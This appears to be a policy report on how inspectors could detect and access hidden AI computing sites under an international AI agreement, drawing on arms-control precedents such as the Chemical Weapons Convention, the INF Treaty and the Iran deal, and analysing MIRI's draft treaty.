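Tracking payments has similar limits. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware, much as American banks report suspicious transactions. One such report in the early 2010s helped expose an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But shell companies can obscure who is paying, and a government can pay its own manufacturer through a state bank without involving a foreign one.

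### Intercepted messages

Communications can reveal a site at any stage, even while it is only a plan. Baker and colleagues include *signals intelligence* (intercepting communications) and hacking among the methods that may work without the suspected state's cooperation. Messages can also connect other clues. A customs record could show that 10,000 chips are missing, and a message between two drivers could mention the mill. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on messages that exposed routes to China and Russia.

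Strong encryption, couriers and a rule against discussing the project by phone make interception harder. Intercepted messages are also easy to misread. In the speech that repeated Curveball's claims, Colin Powell also cited an Iraqi officer's order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions as evidence of concealment. Historians who later studied captured Iraqi records concluded that the government had been trying to comply with the UN's demands, but after years of Iraqi deception, American analysts expected the worst.

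### Why most alarms are false

Suppose analysts have 1,000 candidate sites, of which 5 are illicit. They combine their clues into a screen that catches 90% of illicit sites and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent ones. Even a screen this accurate flags mostly innocent sites, with an average of about 50 innocent sites flagged and 4.5 illicit ones.

MIRI's draft allows 20 inspections a year. If inspectors used all 20 on alarms picked at random, they would find 1.7 illicit sites on average and have roughly a 10% to 15% chance of finding none. As with insiders' tips, the problem is the *base rate*, the share of candidate sites that are illicit before screening. When it is only 0.5%, even a small false-alarm rate among legitimate sites produces far more alarms than the illicit sites do.

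A second screen could help a great deal. Suppose it has the same error rates and analysts inspect only sites that both screens flag. If the errors are unrelated, only 6 or 7 alarms remain and 4 of them are real, so 20 inspections are more than enough. But the errors are probably related, because a cold store that resembles a data center in a photograph also gives off heat and draws steady power. If the second screen also flags half of the innocent sites that the first wrongly flagged, much of the advantage disappears.

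| Invented case, with 5 illicit sites | Alarms | Real ones among them | Found in 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, one screen | 54 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 candidates, two screens with unrelated errors | 6.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 candidates, two screens with related errors | 29 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 candidates, one screen | 504 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

When the first clue is an image, the best second clue is one that fails for different reasons. A supplier's delivery note or an insider's letter can show whether a building is a data center or a cold store when another image would not.

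The last row may be closer to reality. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting the hospitals and cold stores. Covering small sites therefore makes the search much harder. The 90% in the example is also optimistic, because it assumes the screen works equally well on people trying to defeat it.

These numbers are less discouraging if the aim is deterrence. With 1,000 candidates and one screen, each illicit site has about a one in three chance of inspection in a given year. That risk would deter some governments but not others.

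No formula determines how many inspections are enough. Under a ban on all nuclear tests proposed in the early 1960s, inspectors would have had to check suspicious tremors on site, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

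### Evidence that agencies will not show

An international inspectorate would get much of its best evidence from national intelligence agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them, according to Baker and colleagues. They think states would be reluctant to let an international body do its own spying, since that would create a new intelligence risk for everyone. States with weak agencies would have to rely on the stronger ones. In an agreement that included the United States and China, for instance, other members might trust those two to watch each other.

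Agencies hold back evidence because it can reveal how they got it. If they disclose an intercepted call, the target learns which phone to stop using. A satellite photograph shows how much detail the satellite can capture and when it passed overhead. In December 1995 the American ambassador in Delhi used satellite photographs to confront Indian officials over preparations for a nuclear test. India postponed the test, but it had learned what American analysts looked for. In 1998 its engineers worked largely at night and returned equipment to its usual place by morning, and the CIA failed to predict the tests that May.

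When agencies do share, they usually insist on *originator control*, which means the supplying agency decides who else may see the information and how they may use it. The inspectorate might be allowed to read a report but not to show it to its own council, let alone the suspected state. The IAEA had this problem with documents from member states about suspected Iranian work on nuclear weapons. Some of those states would not let the IAEA give Iran copies. Iran called the material forged and complained that it could not answer documents it did not have. In 2009 the IAEA reported that the restrictions were making its discussions with Iran harder.

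An inspectorate can often get around this by finding separate evidence that it can publish, as it would to shield a whistleblower. Suppose a member state intercepts a call about the paper mill. The inspectorate's analysts could buy a commercial satellite image for a few hundred to several thousand dollars, notice the new cooling units, and base their request on those. This fails if nothing looks suspicious from above. The IAEA already routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections.

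Another option is to show the evidence privately to a small group. In February 1993 American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. Within days the board demanded access, which North Korea refused. The United States had persuaded the governments that had to vote without first having to publish the photographs. At an AI inspectorate this would be awkward if the suspected state belonged to that group, as it might under MIRI's draft. A treaty could instead let the inspectorate's director certify that the evidence is adequate, but members would then have to trust the director and whoever briefed the director.

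That trust is fragile because intelligence can be wrong and because inspectors can be suspected of spying. In early 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspectorate in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports strengthened its case. The UN replaced the inspectorate that December, and Hans Blix, who led the new one, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. The same rule makes sense for AI, although it gives intelligence agencies less reason to share because they get nothing in return.

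### Natanz and Kumchang-ri

The discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows how different clues can be combined. On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about a secret site at Natanz, which it described as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December an American research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges. The images showed large halls that Iran later buried.

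Iran had agreed to a visit in October but put it off. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, entered on 21 February 2003, 191 days after the group's announcement. He saw a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges in place and a much larger plant under construction. The access delay may have been longer than 191 days, because by several accounts American intelligence knew about the site before the announcement. The IAEA had little legal basis to insist on entry. Under the rules that then applied, Iran had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

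American analysts wrongly suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor or a plant to extract plutonium at Kumchang-ri, where satellite images showed large-scale digging. The New York Times reported their suspicions on 17 August 1998. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in, while the United States offered food aid and help growing potatoes but denied that it was paying for access.

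The American team began its inspection on 20 May 1999, 276 days after the newspaper report and 65 days after the agreement. It found a large complex of unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. It could not rule out that North Korea had intended some other nuclear use. Even after nine months, an empty tunnel is fairly good evidence that nobody was building a reactor, because a reactor needs heavy construction that is hard to remove without trace, but an empty hall would be much weaker evidence that nobody had been running AI chips.

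## How quickly do arms-control treaties let inspectors in?

The Americans took 276 days to get into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, largely because they had no right to enter and had to negotiate one. Arms-control treaties set the terms of entry in advance, with deadlines that range from two hours to 24 days. The shortest deadlines apply to places that a state has already declared. Inspectors wait longer to enter undeclared places, which makes these rules a less useful model for inspecting hidden AI chips. A deadline also helps only if someone requests an inspection, and governments have been very reluctant to do so.

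### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention grants the broadest right of entry. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

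The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The request names the country, the airport where the team will land, the size and type of the site, and the suspicion, with the information behind it. The accusing state can give the exact location later. This is a sensible precaution because a Council member could warn the suspect, but a guilty government would probably guess the site anyway.

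The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41, to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A member that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The OPCW starts preparing as soon as the request is in order, and the Council's discussions are not allowed to delay it. In the invented case, by contrast, the council argued for four days before the inspectorate could do anything.

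The OPCW must tell the host state at least 12 hours before its inspectors land which site they will inspect. The host does not have to open the site as soon as they arrive in the country.

| Time | What must happen at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The OPCW names the site to the host state |
| Landing | The team presents its mandate at the airport |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
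| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after landing | The team is at the perimeter and starts its own exit monitoring |
| 108 hours after landing | The host lets the team in |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The treaty lets a host delay inspectors' entry for up to 120 hours, or five days, after learning which site they want to inspect. At most declared facilities, the limit is 39 hours, including the notice given before the team lands. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours. The maximum delay is therefore about three times as long at the sites a cheater would choose.

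Most of the extra time is for negotiating the perimeter. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects a guilty host to propose a much narrower one, but the convention's annex rules this out because any alternative must contain the whole area the accuser requested. A host can still gain from proposing a wider perimeter, which keeps inspectors farther from the suspicious building while they watch the exits and gives them more buildings to search in their 84 hours. If the sides have not agreed after 72 hours at the site, the host's proposed perimeter is used, although the host must still give access to the area in the original request. Greengarden suggests that the accuser prepare several acceptable perimeters beforehand to shorten the negotiation.

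### Who watches the gate

Inspectors may be unable to see what leaves during the first two of those five days. For the first 24 hours after the notice, nobody has to record anything. For up to another 24 hours, the host can keep the records itself, as traffic logs, photographs or video, and hand them over when the team reaches the site. A host that has just emptied a building can't be trusted to keep these records. Inspectors stand at the exits themselves only in the last three days. The paper mill's operators also had two days before anyone reached the gate, so that part of the invented case is no harsher than the real treaty.

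Once the team arrives, it may log, photograph and film every vehicle that leaves, working from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. It may go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for exits the host did not declare. It may also search departing vehicles under managed access. The host need not show inspectors a vehicle's full load, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show them that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation.

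Inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars, and they may not search anyone or anything entering. This probably matters less at a chemical plant, where the incriminating equipment is heavy and the chemicals are dangerous to carry. At a data center, an employee could leave with a drive full of job logs in a coat pocket, or with several AI chips in the boot of a car. Negotiators who copied these rules into an AI agreement would need to drop the exemption. They would also need a rule about the site's network cables, since an operator can send data out through them.

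### How the other agreements compare

Negotiators answered the same questions differently in five other agreements. The *Additional Protocol* is a voluntary supplement to a country's inspection agreement with the IAEA. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. States began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. The 2015 Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

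| Agreement | Who can ask | Who can block | Sites covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | 31 of the Council's 41 members | Any site | Notice 12 hours before landing; entry up to 108 hours after landing |
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA | Nobody has a vote | Declared sites; elsewhere mainly to take samples | 24 hours, or 2 during a visit already under way |
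| INF Treaty | Either side | Nobody, within a yearly quota that fell from 20 to 10 | Listed missile bases and support sites | 16 hours before landing, then 9 hours from naming the site |
| New START | Either side | Nobody, within a quota of 18 a year | Listed bases and other listed facilities | 32 hours before landing; the team names the site after landing |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Any member state | 22 of the Council's 51 members, by withholding approval | Any area of up to 1,000 square kilometres | Team lands within 6 days of the request |
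| 2015 Iran deal | The IAEA | 4 of the commission's 8 members, by withholding support | Undeclared sites in Iran | Up to 24 days from the request for access |

The Additional Protocol has the shortest notice, at two hours. This applies when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection or to check its design, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). They can then ask to see another building on the same site. The rule came after inspectors in Iraq had visited the agreed buildings at Tuwaitha for years while Iraqi scientists did secret work in others nearby. An AI inspectorate could use the same rule at a declared campus, where an operator might show inspectors one hall and run a forbidden job in the next.

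The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before it inspects "any location specified by the Agency" outside declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Its inspectors may go there only to take environmental samples, such as dust that may contain uranium, and a state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means. The IAEA counted 141 states with an Additional Protocol in force at the end of March 2023.

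A 24-hour deadline also doesn't guarantee entry within 24 hours. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran under the protocol. Iran refused, and the protocol gave inspectors no way to force entry. The agency's board called on Iran to cooperate in June. Inspectors visited one place in August, about seven months after the request, and the other in September.

Under the missile treaties, inspectors could announce their arrival without saying which base they would visit. Under the INF Treaty, a team gave 16 hours' notice and could wait until it was in the country to name a base. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and related equipment from leaving that base and nine hours to get the inspectors there. New START worked in much the same way, with a longer warning before landing. The host knew for a day or more that inspectors were coming, but to be safe it would have had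 to remove any evidence of violations from every base on the list.

This works well only if there is a list. In early 1987 the United States demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. When the Soviet government began to accept the idea, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right at American defence plants and intelligence sites, and Washington narrowed its demand to listed locations. A hidden paper mill would not be on any list, so the fast procedure would not cover it.

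Before inspectors could travel under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve the inspection within 96 hours of the request. Twenty-two governments could therefore block an inspection by not voting, whereas not voting in the chemical weapons council helps an inspection go ahead. This difference would matter for AI because many governments would rather not take sides in a dispute between the United States and China. Travel after approval should be fairly quick, because the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires members to choose entry points from which a team can reach any inspection area within 24 hours.

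A six-day wait is tolerable for evidence of an underground explosion because aftershocks continue for days or weeks, and radioactive gases can seep out of the ground for longer. Argon-37, one of the gases inspectors would look for, has a half-life of 35 days. An operator can delete a training log in seconds, so an AI agreement with the same timetable would be much weaker.

### Iran's 24 days

The Iran deal's deadline for giving inspectors access is probably the most disputed in arms control. It applied to undeclared places where the IAEA suspected nuclear work or other forbidden activity, not to Iran's declared enrichment plants, which inspectors could visit daily. The procedure also included a way to settle disputes over access, which the Additional Protocol lacks.

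The IAEA would first explain its concerns and ask Iran for a clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access. Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days from the request to agree on a visit or another way to resolve the matter. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran had to do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans, voting together, could outvote the other three.

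Critics thought that 24 days gave Iran far too long to hide evidence, and could point to Iranian sites that workers had cleaned before inspectors entered. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, and that earlier disputes over access had dragged on for months or years without any deadline. Both were right, since whether 24 days was too long depended on what kind of evidence a violation would leave. The exchange of questions before the formal request had no time limit, so Iran could have had more than 24 days' notice. The commission is not known to have ever voted on access. The United States left the deal in 2018, which removed one of the five votes the procedure relied on.

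### Nobody has ever asked

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the chemical treaty came into force in 1997. No later request is known. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and that Cuba had accused the United States over the U.S. base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accuser requested an inspection.

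The same thing seems to be happening over Sudan. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the United States told other members that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024 and that it had imposed sanctions in response. It repeated the charge at the OPCW in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. The Sudan Tribune (2026) reported in September that the United States had said Sudan's own inquiry was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection. Sudan answered that it had invited American experts to investigate and had received no reply. The United States could have tested Sudan's sincerity by requesting a challenge inspection, as any member of the treaty can.

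One common explanation is fear of retaliation. A state that requests an inspection may soon face one at its own most sensitive laboratory. Greengarden thinks that several states could share the risk by filing a request jointly, and that the Council would block a retaliatory request as frivolous. The second claim seems too confident, because blocking a request takes 31 votes within 12 hours. That threshold makes it hard for a suspect's allies to block an honest request, but it makes a retaliatory request equally hard to block.

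Accusers also have to explain their suspicions, which could expose an intelligence source. Tucker believed that this may have held the United States back over Iran. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect could claim that they proved its innocence, even if it moved the evidence during the five days. The treaty sets no limit on the number of requests, so an accuser may ask again, but it is harder to persuade others of a second accusation after inspectors have found nothing.

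China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must exhaust all other consultations before it requests an inspection. Under that reading, an accuser would have to alert the suspect by first asking for clarification, and the suspect would have ten days to answer. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty's text favours its view. Under Article IX, members "should, whenever possible" try to clarify matters first, but "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. The objection is legally weak, but it can still make requesting an inspection more unpleasant.

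In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) emphasise that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. Syria fits this explanation well. Russia could not have blocked an inspection there by itself, but it could and did veto action against Syria in the UN Security Council. An accuser would have faced all the consequences of a confrontation, with little prospect that a damning report would lead to punishment. The explanation is less convincing for American accusations against Sudan.

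Governments have also had easier options that avoid a formal accusation. The OPCW lists missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom that it carried out under other arrangements. These missions can be slow when the host is unhelpful. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of an inspection at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. Syria cited security concerns, and the team did not get in until 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. After the chlorine attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, OPCW investigators took two weeks to reach the scene. By then the United States, Britain and France had fired missiles at Barzah, where the last two inspections had found nothing forbidden.

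No single explanation covers all these cases, but in each of them one government would have faced the political consequences of making an accusation, while every member would have shared the benefit. The IAEA avoids this problem because its own staff can decide to use the Additional Protocol, and they do so more than a hundred times in a typical year. Most of those visits are to places that states have declared, which makes them less confrontational. Even so, the comparison suggests that an AI inspectorate should be able to start inspections itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically.

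### Could the OPCW keep to its own timetable?

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether the OPCW could carry one out on time. It trains for one, and eight countries had held trial inspections by 2002, according to Tucker. Most of the difficulties are mundane. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which airports its teams should use, although the treaty requires them to. Another 29 gave inspectors visas for a year or less instead of the required two years, and 20 had supplied no usable visa information. Only 51 had given permanent clearance for special flights, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

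The trials that Tucker describes used teams of about ten people, but a large chemical complex might need many more. He held a workshop in which experts worked through an imaginary inspection with a team of 30. Two airlines flew to the suspect country each day, each with only ten free seats, and no charter aircraft was available. At least ten inspectors would have had to wait until the next day to fly, so half a day's notice would have been too short for the whole team to get there.

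An AI inspectorate would have the same problems, and it would be wise to solve them before the first suspected violation. Members could issue visas to inspectors when they join and agree in advance on flights and equipment. Inspectors could also live permanently in the countries with the most AI chips. If they already have offices near the main data centers, a host state cannot delay them at the airport.

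### Living beside the factory at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to stay on site continuously. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a Hercules company plant in Utah. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the Votkinsk factory had assembled, but allowed the SS-25, which the factory still made. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside, so occasional visits could not have shown whether the factory had resumed making the SS-20.

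The Americans monitored the plant's gates and patrolled its perimeter. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile stage, X-rayed missile canisters, and could have up to eight canisters a year opened. They could not move freely inside the factory. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the X-ray machine should work, Soviet officials sent out several missiles without letting the inspectors X-ray them. The inspectors could not stop the shipments, but they knew at once that something had gone wrong, and the two governments settled the dispute within months.

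Resident inspectors can check anything that passes through the gate without giving notice. They would be useful at a declared data center, especially under a limit on chips, because nobody could truck out a thousand servers unnoticed. The work would be more laborious than at Votkinsk, where inspectors could ignore most traffic because a missile stage is several metres long. A single AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to search much more of the traffic. They also couldn't tell from the gate what the chips inside were doing.

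### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union and the United States had argued about inspections for decades before Votkinsk. In 1963 they failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven visits a year to check for secret nuclear tests, partly because of a misunderstanding. Nikita Khrushchev had written to President Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept two or three, believing that American negotiators had privately named a similar number. Kennedy replied that his negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev felt cheated, because he had already persuaded reluctant colleagues to admit foreigners they regarded as spies. The Americans later came down to seven.

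Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have guaranteed much alone. If 50 tremors a year look suspicious and one is a secret test, inspectors who choose at random have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. Better seismology would have helped more than four extra visits, because it would have shortened the list of suspicious tremors. War on the Rocks notes that the two governments were also still disputing inspection procedures and treaty language, though the public argument was mostly about the number of inspections. AI negotiators could easily make the same mistake, because a yearly quota is easier to explain than the rules for choosing a site.

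### What treaties have and have not included

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database compiled by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden of the ways states check each other's promises. Where a treaty had only two parties, they inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. This makes sense, because two states can manage visits to each other, but arranging them among a hundred would be chaotic. An international team's findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

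International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. This is encouraging for an AI agreement with many members, because an inspectorate could install such equipment at declared sites in advance. The equipment would help less with hidden sites. These figures describe how negotiators wrote treaties and do not show that one kind of inspector caught more violations than another.

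The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with other states' national technical means, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two parties. Most come from agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had satellites to protect. However, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, contains both kinds of clause, and the nuclear test-ban treaty forbids interference with national technical means. The database may leave out these provisions or classify them differently. They show that large groups of states can agree to such rules, although they rarely have.

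An AI agreement would have good reason to ban concealment, because otherwise a state could put a false roof over a data center's cooling fans and insist that it had done nothing wrong. With a ban, the roof itself would be a violation, and inspectors could ask about it before they knew what was underneath.

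## What access would the proposed AI agreements give?

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, bans deliberate concealment and gives inspectors the right to enter suspected sites within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the 24 hours begin only when a council calls for the inspection. In the November 2025 version, that council would initially consist of the United States and China, so if either were suspected of cheating, it could block the inspection before the deadline applied.

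### What inspectors would be checking

The draft limits any group of chips outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents, whether the chips are in one place or networked to work together, so an unmonitored building could hold at most two standard H100 servers. A training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. It also forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed when the agreement began.

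Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses that need more study. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming a fast, low-precision number format and chips that run at half their top speed. The same assumptions give these times for larger sites:

| H100s at the site | Time to 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins |
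|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The paper mill's 10,000 chips would therefore reach the banned amount of computation in little more than a day, or in just under three days at the slower speed assumed for the invented case. No plausible inspection could stop that run in time. But the chips would themselves be a violation, whatever they were used for, and inspectors would need to find only 17 of them. At large hidden sites, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on the limit on chips.

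Inspection works less well for small sites. A group of 16 H100s could break the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days, and an inspector would find only two servers that anyone is allowed to own. The limit on chips may also have to fall. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has dropped about threefold a year, so a job that takes 16 chips today might need only five or six next year and two the year after. The draft bans much AI research partly for this reason, and its drafters mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors may therefore be unable to find many of the sites they would have a right to enter.

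### From a request to the gate

Under Article X, a member state may request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Analysts at the agreement's technical body can also bring a case to the Executive Council, so an inspection does not require one government to accuse another. The Council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or do nothing. The draft sets no deadline for this decision, and nothing else in it would have shortened the 18 days that assessment and voting took in the invented case.

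Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to grant access. At the paper mill, this limit would have replaced three days of notice and shortened the wait for access from 21 days to 19.

During the 24-hour notice period, officials from a member state may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the chemical convention, which exempts people and private cars. But the officials have to reach the site before they can watch it. The draft suggests that teams should be able to reach every declared facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but a hidden site could be much farther away. If officials need 14 hours to reach the mill from their embassy, the exits go unwatched for more than half of the notice period. Article X does not require the host to record the traffic before they arrive.

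Article X also leaves open how long inspectors may stay, how much of a site they may search and what the host may cover. It directs inspectors to protect sensitive information and to pass on only what concerns the agreement. The draft leaves many details to later annexes, which is reasonable at this stage, but those details could decide whether an inspection works. For example, inspectors might enter a campus of 30 buildings after 24 hours, then spend a week arguing about which areas they may search.

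Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. That could be plenty for large sites, but a state could split the mill's 10,000 chips into groups of 16 and put them in 625 rooms. Inspectors would then need 31 years to visit every room. Linking the rooms for a single training run would break the rules, but an inspector in any one room would see only a legal number of chips. A treaty could reduce the problem by letting one inspection cover several addresses, which the draft neither allows nor forbids.

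Declared facilities would be monitored much more closely. Their operators would accept continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. These checks would not require a vote or advance notice. At sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, the draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring. Armed forces would probably insist on this, but it gives a cheating government a reason to classify a facility as military.

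### Asking questions first

A government that has doubts about another state but does not yet want an inspection could use Article XI. It would notify that state and inform the Council. The other state would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the first government could ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection.

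The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution* compare the five days with the ten allowed by the chemical convention. The drafters chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly, and think even five days may be too long. Scher and colleagues also hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

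Questions are a good way to clear up misunderstandings. An unusual power reading may come from a new aluminium smelter, and a few documents could prove it. But if the suspicion is correct, asking questions warns the host. The state could take its full five days to answer, wait for the Council's decision, and then take another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Even if the Council decided instantly, the operators would have had six days to hide the evidence.

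Article X does not require consultations before an inspection, and negotiators should make this explicit. Otherwise, the Chemical Weapons Convention's dispute over prior consultations could recur and lengthen the warning from one day to six.

### Who approves the inspectors?

Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which suggests that most approvals would happen in advance. However, the draft sets no deadline for approvals and doesn't stop a host from withdrawing one after the Council's call. A host could therefore accept its duty to grant access within 24 hours and still reject every inspector.

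In September 2023 Iran used a power in its agreement with the IAEA to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members object to names on its standing list of inspectors, but to limit abuse, it doesn't let them remove anyone from a team once they have received notice of an inspection. An AI agreement could include the same rule.

A host could still keep the list of approved inspectors short. Suppose it accepts only 12 inspectors, a team needs eight, and each person has a 60% chance of being free to travel immediately. The chance of assembling a team is then about 44%. With 30 inspectors, it would be nearly 100%. The agreement therefore needs a minimum length for each list as well as a deadline.

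Suitable inspectors may be scarce. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If only a few dozen people can do the job, a host gains more by rejecting one of them.

The rule also leaves it unclear who gives the second approval when the technical body's analysts raise a case, since no state has requested the inspection.

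### Could the accused veto the inspection?

The draft has two published versions, which differ most on who decides. One is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the other is the November 2025 paper. In Article III of the website version, a conference of all member states elects the Executive Council.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
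|---|---|---|
| Council | All member states elect it | United States and China at first |
| Approval of an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Inspectors | Officials of a new international agency | Inspectors from approved lists |
| Searches at the exits | Officials of a member state or the agency | Officials of a member state |
| Changing the cap of 20 a year | Majority | Consensus |

Article III in the paper by Scher and colleagues does not bar an accused member from voting, and a proposal fails if the members cannot reach consensus. China or the United States could thus block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's, and adding members to the Council would add vetoes. The rule seems deliberate, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that the Council approves challenge inspections by unanimous consensus.

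Copying the majority rule from the website into the paper would change nothing at first, since a majority of two is two. The rule would help only on a larger council. On a council of 15, for example, an accused member would need seven others to withhold their support.

The drafters have a serious argument for consensus. They believe that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that powerful countries will join only if it suits their national security. Both might stay out if a council could send foreigners into their military data centers without their consent. The drafters also expect the two governments to check on each other independently, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, unfiltered. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would know about the veto and would still have its own satellites and informants.

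A veto is strong evidence that a site is illicit only if governments rarely veto inspections of innocent sites, and a government with many secrets could easily veto them often. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that a Chinese site is illicit. They expect China to veto an inspection 90% of the time if the site is illicit, and 30% of the time if it is innocent but contains military secrets. A veto would then raise their estimate to 43%. If they expected China to veto only 5% of inspections at such innocent sites, a veto would raise it to 82%.

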